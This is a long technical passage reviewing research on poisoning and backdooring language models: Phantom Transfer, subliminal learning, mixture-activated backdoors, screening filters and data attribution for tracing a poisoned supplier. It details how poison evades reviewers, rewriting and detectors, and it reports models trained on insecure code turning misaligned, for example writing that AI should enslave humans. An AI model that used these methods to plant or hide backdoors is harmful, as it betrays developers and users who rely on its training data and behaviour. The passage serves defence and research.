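Detectors built for one kind of AI often failed on another, and some had trouble with weaker backdoors, which can still be enough to compromise a widely used agent. In a competition on large language models, four teams' detectors separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly. But when the program tried these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, the worst did little better than guessing. Detectors for an earlier question-answering competition lost only a little accuracy on weak backdoors.

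Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. They found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model, and they recommend combining audits with checks on data and provenance.

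The newer methods do not change this conclusion. Microsoft's scanner avoids the enormous search only if the model outputs poisoned examples from its training data, and model diffing requires the earlier version of the model.

### Biases without a trigger

Audits that search for a trigger won't find a bias that appears in every conversation. Haselhorst and colleagues exclude such biases from their method's scope. Ordinary prompts would bring out the bias, so the copy would learn it too, and the two models would no longer differ.

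If a supplier had slipped in examples favoring one company's products, model diffing might reveal the bias by ranking the company's name high among the changes. But the name could rank just as high after training on honest customer-service records from that company, so someone would still have to decide whether the change was wanted.

Comparing models can't establish intent either. Haselhorst and colleagues found that the Chinese model Qwen2.5 differed from its reference model on politically sensitive topics, though less clearly than the backdoored models did. They could not tell whether anyone had deliberately trained it to censor these topics or the difference was a side effect of post-training.

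### From a recovered trigger to a supplier

An audit can supply the failure that data attribution needs. If an audit of the coding assistant turned up D's file path, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Run the assistant on coding tasks with and without the path, to confirm that the path causes the dangerous command.
2. Save one full input and the harmful response.
3. Use them as the query for an attribution method, which ranks the training examples.
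4. Look up the suppliers of the highest-ranked examples in the provenance records.

If the assistant leaked one of D's examples in its output, the developer could find the supplier faster by searching the training data for that example and checking its source in the records. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests with fixed replies, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

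Searching the data for the recovered trigger is less dependable. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoors. In one of the insecure-code models, Microsoft's scanner recovered a code fragment that worked as a trigger but looked nothing like the planted phrase about the year. A developer who searched the data for that fragment might find only innocent examples. Attribution may work better because it also uses the harmful response.

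Saved checkpoints could narrow the search further. If the developer had trained on the five deliveries one after another and saved the model after each, it could try the path on every checkpoint. If the dangerous command first appeared in the checkpoint saved after D's delivery, D would be the main suspect. If the developer didn't know the trigger, it could compare the checkpoints saved before and after training on D's data. Poison would make up 1.25% of that delivery, still far below its share in the model-diffing tests.

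This approach fails if the developer mixes the deliveries. If the developer shuffled all 100,000 examples and saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints, each interval would contain about 2,000 examples from every supplier, and about 25 of D's would be poisoned. The developer could use the checkpoints to find when the assistant learned the command, but not which supplier's data it came from. Training on one supplier's data at a time would avoid the problem, but models tend to forget earlier material, so the assistant might perform worse.

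The developer could instead fine-tune five separate copies of the starting model, each on one supplier's data, and try the path on all of them. This would take about as much computing as one run on the full mixture, because each copy would see only 20,000 examples. It could expose two suppliers that had each planted the same backdoor, which leaving out one supplier at a time would not. But it would miss a backdoor that needed both suppliers' data to work.

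Developers can save checkpoints of the model between stages of training, and these are useful even if the dataset was shuffled. If the path already triggered the command before preference training began, the preference data can't have been the original cause.

Without such comparisons or records, an audit can't identify the supplier who poisoned the data. The trigger may even point to the wrong company. In the pretraining attack that used file paths, the paths contained the name of the company the attacker targeted.

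## Whether poisoned examples can be recognized in the data

Every screening method relies on poisoned data differing measurably from clean data. The difference might be visible in a single example, such as an odd word or a harmful answer, or only when a filter compares thousands of examples. Supporters of screening expect to find such a difference because examples that matched clean data in every respect could not teach a model anything different. Critics accept this but argue that a difference can be too faint for any realistic filter to detect and still be strong enough to affect a model.

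In the invented coding assistant case, supplier D's poison contains the file path and the unsafe command, so a reviewer who knew about the attack could recognize every example. Some recent attacks use examples that even a fully informed reviewer can't recognize.

### Traits that the training data never shows

The discovery of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, cast doubt on screening. Researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student's preference for owls increased, although no list mentioned them. Anthropic reports the same effect for other animals, trees and misalignment (harmful goals or values), and with code or written reasoning in place of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to learned capabilities and backdoors.

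The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's. The student then picks up a little of everything that distinguishes the teacher, whatever the output is about.

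This dependence also limits the danger. The Decoder reports that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. An outside supplier would therefore need the developer's base model, which is easy to get if the model is open-weight but much harder if a lab keeps it private.

Filtering by content does little against subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favorite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks confirmed that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Training on the paraphrases still raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The researchers suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it.

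Emergent misalignment is a different problem, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions and wrote that AI should enslave humans. A filter for insecure code could catch those training examples, but a reviewer who saw them would probably expect them to cause nothing worse than bad code. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data could pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned.

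### Phantom Transfer

The strongest evidence against screening is Phantom Transfer, an attack that Draganov and colleagues described in February 2026 in a paper they have since revised. It adapts subliminal learning to ordinary instructions and answers. A teacher model with a hidden bias in favor of one subject wrote short answers to the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and filters removed any answer that seemed to refer to the subject. The remaining examples, such as a question about the capital of Spain answered with "Madrid," looked like data for teaching a model to be brief.

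The subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers used two teachers and four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2), then asked each student 50 questions, such as what its favorite country was. Over 32 training runs, the students named the teacher's subject 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% for students trained on short answers from a neutral teacher. Unlike earlier subliminal learning, the attack worked between unrelated models, for example from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

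Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defenses on the data, including a baseline that deleted a tenth of the examples at random. The table gives average attack success rates for the six main defenses on data from the Gemma 3 teacher.

| Treatment of the data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 55.7% |
| Word-frequency filter | 51.6% |
| Word-frequency filter that compares the data with a clean version | 52.8% |
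| Language-model reviewer | 53.3% |
| Fully informed language-model reviewer | 47.7% |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 35.9% |

With the same data and no defense, the attack succeeded about 51% of the time. Random deletion is unlikely to strengthen the attack, so differences of around five points are probably noise. Only rewriting made a clearly larger difference, and even then most of the effect remained.

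The fully informed reviewer, GPT-5.1-mini, received a description of the method, the subject and the signs to look for. It flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the subject. Such filters flag at least as large a share of a clean dataset, so these flags are hardly evidence of poisoning.

Four other filters, including versions of spectral signatures and activation clustering, did not stop the attack either. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the attack still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time.

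The last defense was a classifier with advantages no real developer would have. It was a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on labeled samples of clean data and all four poisons to sort new examples into those five classes. Its accuracy was roughly 30% according to the paper's main text and 40% according to an appendix, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing every example it did not label clean stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

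The classifier beat guessing, so the poisoned data differs from clean data. A few examples have traces that a person could notice. In the pro-UK data, a list of party supplies includes "bin liners", and an answer in the pro-Catholic data says that accounting exists to "faithfully record" financial activity. A stronger reviewer than GPT-5.1-mini might find more of these traces, and the researchers did not formally test human reviewers. The pro-UK attack still worked after the rewriting model changed "bin liners" to "trash bags" and similar British phrases to American ones, so such wording can't explain the whole effect.

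Questioning the finished models was more effective than examining their data. When the researchers asked pro-Reagan models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judge model flagged a problem in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over several turns, hardly distinguished the pro-Reagan models from the clean one. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. An auditor who didn't know the planted trait could almost always detect a preference for a particular word, but not a trait that the model expressed through its general behavior.

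Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoored version, which made models favor Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. It survived both the informed reviewer and rewriting, and direct questions exposed it much less often than the version without a backdoor.

### The share of poison and differences in bulk

Phantom Transfer is much less of a threat when poison is rare. Most of its datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and even the backdoor dataset was half poisoned. In the five-supplier case, 0.25% of the data is poisoned, and a supplier that provided a fifth of the data could poison at most 20% of the total.

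The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well in Gemma 3 as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Adding clean data therefore weakens this attack, whereas it made almost no difference to the gibberish backdoor that needed 250 documents.

The results also varied unpredictably with the public figure chosen. The researchers planted a preference for each of 30 public figures in three sizes of Gemma 3. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the share of answers naming the chosen person rose by at least 10 percentage points for only 11 of the 30. It rose by 54 points for Neil Armstrong and not at all for Angela Merkel or Pablo Picasso.

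An attack that must poison a large share of the data is easier to detect by counting flags across a whole delivery. Suppose a weak test flags 50% of clean examples and 60% of poisoned ones, which makes it nearly useless for judging a single example. In a delivery of 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, it would flag about 2,700, compared with 2,500 if all were clean. Chance typically changes that count by only about 35, so the extra 200 would be noticeable. In supplier D's delivery of 20,000 examples, the 250 poisoned ones would add only 25 flags, while chance would change the count by about 70. Even a clear excess doesn't prove poisoning, because honest suppliers' counts can differ too.

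Low-rate attacks of other kinds have also escaped detection. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a dataset with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, or about 2% of the total. The poisoned examples were meant to help extract private training data from the finished model. Most of the configurations tested found none of them.

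A filter can also miss poisoned examples that differ greatly from clean ones if it removes examples from the wrong end of the scale. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that poisoned examples were more fluent than clean ones. In a set of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones. A filter that removed the examples with the highest perplexity caught none of the poison. A filter that removed unusually fluent text would have done well, but the developer would have had to think of it beforehand, and an attacker could respond by writing less fluently.

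Language models can judge a whole dataset better than they can judge single examples, though they need help. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether an AI could predict, before training, which kinds of misbehavior a dataset would cause. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. A more elaborate system scored 0.80. GPT-5 searched each dataset of 1,000 examples and reported any corrupting patterns, and a simple statistical model combined ratings of the report with results from earlier training runs.

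That score is good enough to help a developer decide which deliveries to examine, but not to approve deliveries automatically. When the researchers mixed bad examples into real training data, the bad examples made up at least 10% of it, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system would work at a poison rate of 0.25%. Removing the examples the system flagged in a real dataset usually made models choose fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

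Egan and colleagues look for a hidden trait in what several datasets from the same teacher do to a model. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and record how its parameters change. The datasets teach different skills to different degrees, but a trait that the teacher puts into everything should change every copy by about the same amount. The method therefore looks for the direction

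û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. If the directions vary independently, this amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by its variance.

Suppose three datasets change the trait by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1, and a coding skill by 2, 5 and 8. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the skill accounts for most of it. Dividing each average by the variance of the changes (0.02 for the trait and 6 for the skill) gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill, so the result is almost entirely a change in the trait. The developer can then exaggerate that change in a model and see which new topics appear in its output.

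In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, this method recovered planted animal preferences without any information about them, and removing the direction it found suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of skill. It could suit a developer that buys several datasets from a vendor and suspects that the same compromised model generated them all. But the method always returns a direction, so finding one doesn't prove that a hidden trait exists.

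### Poison that works only in a mixture

Fine-tuning on each delivery separately can also miss poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues describe poisoned examples that have little effect alone but create a backdoor once someone adds clean examples of the same task. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. A student model trained on them never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

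The researchers then added 100,000 clean number sequences, written for users with other names or no name. The student answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Extra training time does not explain this, because training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

The table gives results from four of their experiments.

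| Planted behavior | Trigger | Poisoned data without the added clean data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | An instruction to care only about passing the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as a 7 | A white patch on the image | 9.8% | 60.5% |

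The rise in misaligned answers is the smallest but probably the most worrying. The untrained model gave such answers 4.3% of the time, so a safety test of a model trained only on the poisoned examples would have found almost nothing.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a number sequence) and the trigger (the name Michael), so these examples alone don't show which one goes with German. Training produces the association that requires the smallest change to the model. This is the association with the task, because the task makes up much more of the input than the name does. The student therefore associates German with number sequences, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so when they are included, only the name can account for the trait.

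The model predicts that, in a conversation containing the trigger, the student will show this fraction of the teacher's trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
- a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, with a much smaller than c.

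In the researchers' illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term in the denominator from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data the developer adds.

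The experiments broadly agree with this. When general instructions replaced the clean number sequences, the student gave no German answers, and with 100,000 clean sequences it needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn German. The formula does not explain why one of the two language models learned German from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The researchers present the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and they tested only small models, mostly with a light form of fine-tuning.

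These results seem to conflict with Phantom Transfer, where clean data weakened the attack. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) also found that mixing in data from a trusted model reduced both subliminal learning and the useful skills the student gained. The trigger probably explains the difference. A general preference has no particular feature to attach to, so clean examples contradict it. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their data, the German answers disappeared.

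A developer therefore can't clear a supplier by fine-tuning a model on its delivery alone and finding nothing wrong. This test is most likely to miss a backdoor when the delivery is small and mostly poison, because the other suppliers may then provide the clean examples the backdoor needs. Supplier D's delivery contains 19,750 clean examples, so testing it alone might work if enough of them involve similar tasks without the file path. A safer test would mix each delivery with trusted examples of the same task before fine-tuning.

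The trigger could also be an accidental formatting feature, such as a template that only one supplier uses. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this. The developer should still keep the supplier's name in its provenance records, outside the text that the model trains on.

### Poison that filters and rewriting remove

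Many attacks still leave obvious traces. The filters that failed against Phantom Transfer caught every example of a standard backdoor with a made-up trigger word. Draganov and colleagues ran the fully informed reviewer on two datasets whose examples look harmless one at a time, one of which trains a model to adopt Hitler's persona. The reviewer flagged every poisoned example in both datasets and almost no clean ones.

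Another test mixed 1,035 examples that carried a hidden code with 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice questions. A reviewer that knew the code removed every coded example and kept every ordinary one, but a real developer would rarely have such a detailed description of the attack.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in a cleaner style before pretraining, which removes some poison even when they aren't looking for it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tests how this rewriting affects planted comments that have already passed the quality filters. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 257 to 310 pages for each kind of attack, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

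| What the attacker planted | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger of a jailbreak backdoor | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer from the same jailbreak | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting preserves a text's meaning, so it removes strange strings but keeps opinions. If only 6.7% of triggers survive, an attacker would have to get about 15 times as many comments past the filters. Planting a claim would take only about 1.5 times as many. The triggers were meaningless strings, so these numbers probably don't apply to an ordinary file path like supplier D's.

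A planted claim is visible to anyone who reads the text, but a paid comment saying that Boeing is better than Airbus may be identical to an honest one, and no filter can tell two identical texts apart. A developer could search for claims that appear on an unusual number of pages, but people also repeat opinions they sincerely hold.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would measure how well the attack and the filters work as poison becomes rarer. Researchers could mix Phantom Transfer data with deliveries from several simulated suppliers, lowering the poison rate from 40% to below 1%. At each rate, they would check whether the trait still appears and whether any test of a whole delivery can find the poisoned one. If the attack stops working while the tests can still detect the poison, supporters of screening are right about this kind of poison. If the attack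 still works at 1% and the tests find nothing, screening can't protect a developer from a supplier that uses it.

The experiment should include versions with a trigger and plenty of clean examples of the same task, because Clarke and colleagues' results suggest these could work at low rates. It should also use stronger reviewers than GPT-5.1-mini, including people, and plant something more harmful than a favorite country. An unsafe command like the one from supplier D has to be exact, so it may be much harder to teach through data that never shows it.

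None of this would be very expensive. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, each fine-tuning run on an open model took about an hour on one GPU, and the whole study cost several thousand dollars.

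## Whether attribution scores find the examples that caused the behavior

Data attribution ranks training examples by how much they seem to have contributed to a harmful response. Critics suspect that many of the highest-ranked examples resemble the response but didn't cause it. In the invented coding assistant case, suppliers A, B, C and E delivered clean examples containing the same file path that triggers supplier D's backdoor. A method that scores examples by resemblance would also rank those highly, and the developer might accuse an innocent company.

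Supporters of attribution scores reply that the better methods estimate causation, because they estimate how the model would have behaved without the example. To judge whether a score has found the cause, the developer has to know what the score estimates and whether the behavior disappears after retraining the model without the top-ranked examples.

### What a score measures

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that attribution methods often disagree because they answer different questions, even when they all calculate correctly. They define the influence of training example k on a prompt q as

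influence = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)]

Here θ is the real model, θₖ is the model that would have resulted from some change to example k, B is a number that represents the behavior, and E is the average over the randomness of training. An investigator has to choose B. To define θₖ, they also have to choose how to change the example (deleting it or giving it more weight, for instance) and how the model adjusts (one more training step or complete retraining).

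Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with 40 tokens of explanation, followed by the wrong answer, "A". The investigator could measure any of these:

- the loss on the whole response, in which the answer is only one of 41 tokens
- the loss on the explanation, which ignores the answer
- the answer's logit, the raw score the model gives "A" before it converts scores into probabilities
- the margin, which is the logit of "A" minus the logit of the strongest competing answer

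Deleting an example can change the logit of the model's answer without changing its margin over the alternative. If the deletion lowers the logit of "A" from 8 to 6 and that of "B" from 5 to 3, the margin stays at 3, so the model still answers "A".

The researchers tested how much these choices matter on a clothing-image classifier simple enough for them to compute many influences exactly. They measured agreement between rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking based on the loss agreed with the one based on the margin at 0.75, but with the one based on the logit at only 0.41. Changing the alternative mattered even more. Rankings based on the effect of a single training step and on the estimated effect of letting the model settle at a new optimum agreed at only 0.04, so two careful investigators could give a supplier almost unrelated lists of suspect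 examples.

### Harmless examples that contain the trigger

Li and colleagues then built a backdoor that should defeat any method that only looks for the trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. In 500 poisoned examples, the question contained a trigger phrase and was labeled as part of a "review set", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same kind of phrase, but the question was labeled as part of a "practice set" and kept the right answer. The other 4,000 had no trigger.

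The model learned the combination of trigger and question type. It gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of review questions with the trigger, but still answered about 94% of practice questions with the trigger correctly. A developer who searched the data for the trigger phrase would find 1,000 examples, half of them harmless.

The table shows how well four gradient methods ranked the poisoned examples. A score near 1 means the poison came first, and a random ranking scores about 0.1. Gradient similarity works like TracIn but uses only the final checkpoint. LESS compares the directions of gradients and ignores their size.

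| Method | Whole response | Explanation | Answer's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Only TracIn worked well, and only when the researchers measured the answer itself. TracIn needs checkpoints saved during training, so a developer that had kept none could not have used it.

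The critics' suspicion was correct for a simpler method that compares the model's internal vectors and ignores gradients. It scored 0.49 on average, but it ranked 21% of the harmless examples containing the trigger in its top 500, twice as many as random selection would. TracIn with the answer's logit ranked 0.1% of them in its top 500.

The results were similar on Gemma 2, where TracIn scored 0.86 using the answer's logit and 0.25 using the whole response. On Llama 3.1, the backdoor was weaker, with a 49% success rate, and TracIn scored only 0.46. Its top 500 also included 19% of the harmless examples that contained the trigger, so its near-perfect results on Qwen3-8B don't hold for every model.

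The investigator also needs both the prompt that contained the trigger and the wrong answer it produced. When the researchers kept the trigger in the prompt but asked what had caused the correct answer, TracIn's score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.87 to 0.06, worse than random. When they kept the wrong answer but removed the trigger, it fell to 0.31. If a customer reports only that the coding assistant "ran something dangerous", the developer has to reconstruct the full input before a trace is much use.

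The best part of the output to measure can depend on the fault. In another test, 500 examples had wrong answers and 500 had explanations copied from other questions, on the same topic where possible. Measuring the answer or the margin gave scores of 0.64 to 0.94 for finding the wrong answers, while measuring the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13. Measuring the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations, with gradient similarity scoring 0.60, compared with 0.24 when it measured the margin. For supplier D's poison, the developer would naturally measure the tokens of the unsafe command, but a vaguer fault, such as a change of tone, would leave no single token to measure.

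### Why gradient methods fail in some tests

In their earlier paper on RepT, a method that compares internal vectors and their gradients, Li and colleagues found that competing gradient methods did little better than chance at tracing a backdoor. They attribute this to noisy gradients, the effect of response length, and the close resemblance between the poisoned and clean examples.

Several of these methods did well in another test in the same paper, in which the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B false facts about silver and traced its wrong answers. On average, 97.5% of the ten examples that an influence function ranked highest were false ones, compared with 2.3% for the backdoor. The error in each false fact was a single word, while the backdoor changed the tone of the whole response.

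In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it. When they increased the number of documents per fact from one to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to less than 10%, while EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK found almost none of the right documents after the researchers added irrelevant ones written in the same format as the test question.

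Poison usually has both features, since hundreds of examples teach the same behavior and honest examples look much like them. Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and that averaging over the document buried it. The standard loss makes this worse because

gradient of the standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. The log-odds loss is −log[p / (1 − p)]. If the model has learned a token so well that p is 0.99, the standard loss keeps only a hundredth of that token's signal. This probably also explains why TracIn did so much better than gradient similarity on the conditional backdoor, because early checkpoints date from before the model had learned the poison thoroughly.

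When the researchers switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one setup with misleading documents, the share rose from 1% to 100% for a plain gradient comparison. The tests used artificial facts and single-token answers, so a multi-step command might be harder to trace.

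RepT avoids some of this averaging by using only the last token of the prompt and the first token of the response. That suited the test where it got near-perfect results, in which the backdoor changed the response's tone and no harmless examples contained the trigger. In the science-question test, every response began with an explanation and the wrong answer came at the end, so the first token would reveal little. The researchers did not try RepT on that test, and its results may not extend to that kind of backdoor.

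### No method wins every comparison

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three. Simple comparisons of internal vectors often matched or beat gradient methods at choosing data. Gradient methods were slightly better at tracing facts after the researchers changed names in the documents to prevent word matching.

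Finding unsafe examples is the task closest to tracing poison. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, then made the task harder by adding safe refusals of harmful requests. The table gives average ranking scores, where 1 is perfect. The first three rows are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
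| Comparing internal vectors | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods flagged many refusals as unsafe examples because both discuss harmful requests. This strongly supports the critics, since training on the refusals would have made the model safer. The WildGuard classifier was hardly affected because it could detect whether the response complied. A developer could run such a classifier over the top-ranked examples, provided it can recognize the planted behavior as harmful.

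In a newer study, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods across seven models and five tasks. They found almost no correlation between the rankings of gradient methods and those of methods that compare texts by meaning. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only between methods of the same type, compared with 50% for guessing.

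Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong, and the study did not measure accuracy. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer in a dispute with a supplier should therefore choose the method and the measure before seeing whose examples score highest. It could test its choice beforehand by training a spare copy of the model on examples that plant a harmless backdoor, along with innocent examples that contain the trigger.

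### From insecure code to harmful answers

Attribution is hardest to check by eye when the training examples look nothing like the failure. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in other areas. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models already fine-tuned on the insecure code, one from the Mistral family and one from the Qwen family. They then scored each code example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of those answers.

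The attribution scores had an AUC of 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Similar wording can't easily explain the Mistral result, because the code and the answers were about different things. Before fine-tuning, the same calculation gave 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. The gradients therefore seem to reflect something the models learned from the insecure code.

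The Qwen result would be a very poor basis for an accusation. If one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the secure one would score higher about 40% of the time. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flags 10% of the secure examples would flag about 18% of the insecure ones. With equal numbers of each, more than a third of the flags would be wrong. At the 0.25% poison rate of the five-supplier case, over 99% would be wrong. Even with Mistral's AUC of 0.865, more than 98% of the flags would be wrong at that poison rate if the cutoff still flagged 10% of the secure examples.

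These scores may slightly understate how well the method finds causes. The insecure set as a whole causes misalignment, but some of its examples may have contributed nothing, and a perfect method would rank those low. Reddy and colleagues did not retrain the model without the highest-scoring code examples, so their test can't show whether insecure examples ranked low because the method is weak or because those examples had little effect.

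### Removing the examples and training again

The standard of proof for a cause is to remove the suspected examples, train again in the same way and see whether the behavior disappears. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, write the ideal score for a set of examples S as

influence of S = ℓ(θ without S) − ℓ(θ)

where ℓ is the loss on the response under investigation. A large positive value means the model finds that response much less likely when it has not trained on S.

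An investigator can't find the best set by testing every possible one, because there are more than 10⁷⁵⁷ ways to choose 250 examples from 100,000. Most methods therefore score examples separately and add up the scores. Tailor and colleagues point out that this counts near-duplicates more than once, because each seems important even though the others would have the same effect. So attribution is useful for proposing a set of suspect examples, which retraining can then test.

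Li and colleagues did this with their conditional backdoor. For each method, they removed the 500 highest-ranked examples from the 5,000 and retrained Qwen3-8B. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Examples removed | Share that were poisoned | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Gradient similarity, answer's logit | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| TracIn, whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
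| TracIn, margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer's logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

Removing the top 500 examples in TracIn's best rankings disabled the backdoor almost as completely as removing all the poisoned examples, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

A set of removed examples can pass the test even if some of them didn't contribute to the behavior. TracIn's top 500, ranked by the answer's logit, included about 78 clean examples, whose supplier could fairly object to an accusation based on the whole set. A stronger test would retrain the model on otherwise clean data plus one supplier's disputed examples and check whether the behavior returns. This test can still miss poisoned examples if there are too few of them to plant the behavior without the rest of the poison.

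A supplier isn't cleared just because the behavior persists after its examples are removed. Filtering by gradient similarity removed about 110 poisoned examples but had almost no effect on the backdoor, because the roughly 390 that remained were enough to keep it working.

Chance can also affect the results. Filtering by LESS scores for the whole response removed only about 57 poisoned examples, hardly more than random selection. Yet the average success rate fell to 62%, with a spread of 29 percentage points across the three runs. A developer that retrained only once might have mistaken a lucky run for proof that the method worked.

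### The cost of proof and cheaper substitutes

Retraining is affordable for a modest fine-tuning set, but each test of pretraining data requires repeating the entire pretraining run. To run the test three times, along with three comparison runs that leave out random examples, OpenAI would have to train a model like GPT-6 Astra on more than 60 trillion tokens in total. If the behavior appears only after post-training, OpenAI would have to repeat that as well.

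One substitute is the tail-patch score from the LoRIF tests, which needs only one extra training step on the suspected examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked this score against full retraining, but on only four test samples. The score also measures the effect of further training on an example, which can differ from the effect of removing it. An example that could strengthen the behavior now may not have caused it, and an example the model has already learned thoroughly may produce little further change.

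A developer could also go back to a saved checkpoint and repeat only the last part of training. Jiao and colleagues use runs of 200 steps to compare ways of choosing pretraining data. Such partial reruns work less well for testing whether particular examples caused the behavior, because the checkpoint keeps whatever the model learned from earlier poison.

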